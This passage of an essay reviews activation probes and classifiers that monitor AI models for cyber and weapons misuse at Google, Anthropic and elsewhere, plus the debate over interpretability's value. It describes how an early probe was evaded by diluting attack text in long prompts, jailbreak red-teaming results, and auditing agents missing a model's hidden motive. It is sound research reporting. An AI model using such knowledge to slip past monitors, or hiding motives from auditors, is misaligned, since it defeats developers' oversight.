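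The simple probe failed on long prompts because Kramár and colleagues had trained it on short ones. It averaged its score over the whole prompt, so a few lines of attack in a million words of harmless code barely raised it. The improved probe instead takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. This fix changed how the probe combines its scores and did not require knowing how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

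Combining the two methods worked best. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini products.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every conversation, and a slower classifier, combined with a probe, checks the suspicious ones. The system uses over 40 times less computation than having one language model check everything. Part of that saving comes from checking in two stages, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. A small language model followed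 by a large one had already cut computation by a factor of 5.4, and the version with probes cut it by a further factor of eight. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the company's first system.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a text classifier together were more robust than either alone, apparently because they pick up different signals, as the Lande-Thompson formula requires. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single method that got the protected model to answer all eight forbidden questions in full detail.

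In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a more recent probe for a model from the company Reflection AI. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% under the same limit. Running the probe on an extra GPU slowed the model's output by only 0.6%.

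The comparison may favour the probe, which was trained on more than a million passages labelled by the same process that produced the test's correct answers. A text monitor trained on those labels might close much of the gap. In a replay of earlier attacks, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attackers had adapted to the model, not to the probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their own methods do little against attackers who keep adapting.

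In all three systems the benefit is that measurement takes fewer resources, as with genomic selection. The probes also mostly restrict how people use a model. They stop some harmful answers without changing the model, so they are only indirect evidence about how quickly developers can correct its faults.

### Arguments over the value of interpretability

Researchers had begun to disagree about the field's direction before most of these results appeared. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers cannot rule out dangerous traits such as deception without understanding how their models work. He expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

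Amodei argues for interpretability more as an independent check than as a way to improve models faster. Developers would improve a model by ordinary training and then examine it with interpretability, much as a doctor might order a brain scan. To keep the check independent, they should be very reluctant to train against its results. In the Goodfire studies, by contrast, researchers used internal signals in training and tried to protect those signals in other ways.

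A month later Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued against the mechanistic programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Their main reason was that large neural networks, like the weather or a brain, are complex systems whose behaviour can seldom be explained by a short account of their parts. They argued that an explanation brief enough for a person to follow would leave out most of what the model does, and that years of work on several methods had produced little of practical use.

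Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying a model's internals by starting from patterns across the whole network that correspond to traits such as honesty, and learning to read and control those patterns without first explaining individual neurons or circuits. This preference resembles Johnsson's statistical perspective on the genome. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is weaker for faults that have one large cause. For example, the toxic persona feature gives researchers a simple way to address a broad problem, even if nobody can explain everything else in the model.

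Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a partly similar view from its own results. Earlier in 2025, it had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and it cut back its work on autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks with a checkable result, and try simple methods such as prompting and probing before complicated ones. Nanda and several of the same colleagues also helped build the Gemini probes, which are an example of this approach.

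This approach risks favouring what can be measured soon. The search for genes behind yield would have failed such a test in 2005, but it funded much of the technology that genomic selection later used. Basic research on neural networks might prove useful in a similarly indirect way, though people could use this argument to defend almost any research that has not worked yet.

Opinion at Anthropic also seems to have become more cautious in 2026, at least among the researchers who test the tools. Subhash Kantamneni helped to create the natural language autoencoder and was then one of the CHIVE researchers who found that it gave no uplift. Meanwhile, Anthropic now routinely includes readings of models' internal states in its system cards. This is compatible with the researchers' caution if the readings serve only as leads, but readers can easily take a sentence about what a model "knew" as a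 conclusion.

By Amodei's timetable, the field has about a year left. Even with the natural language autoencoder, auditing agents usually missed a hidden motive and so fell well short of the reliable detection Amodei wanted.
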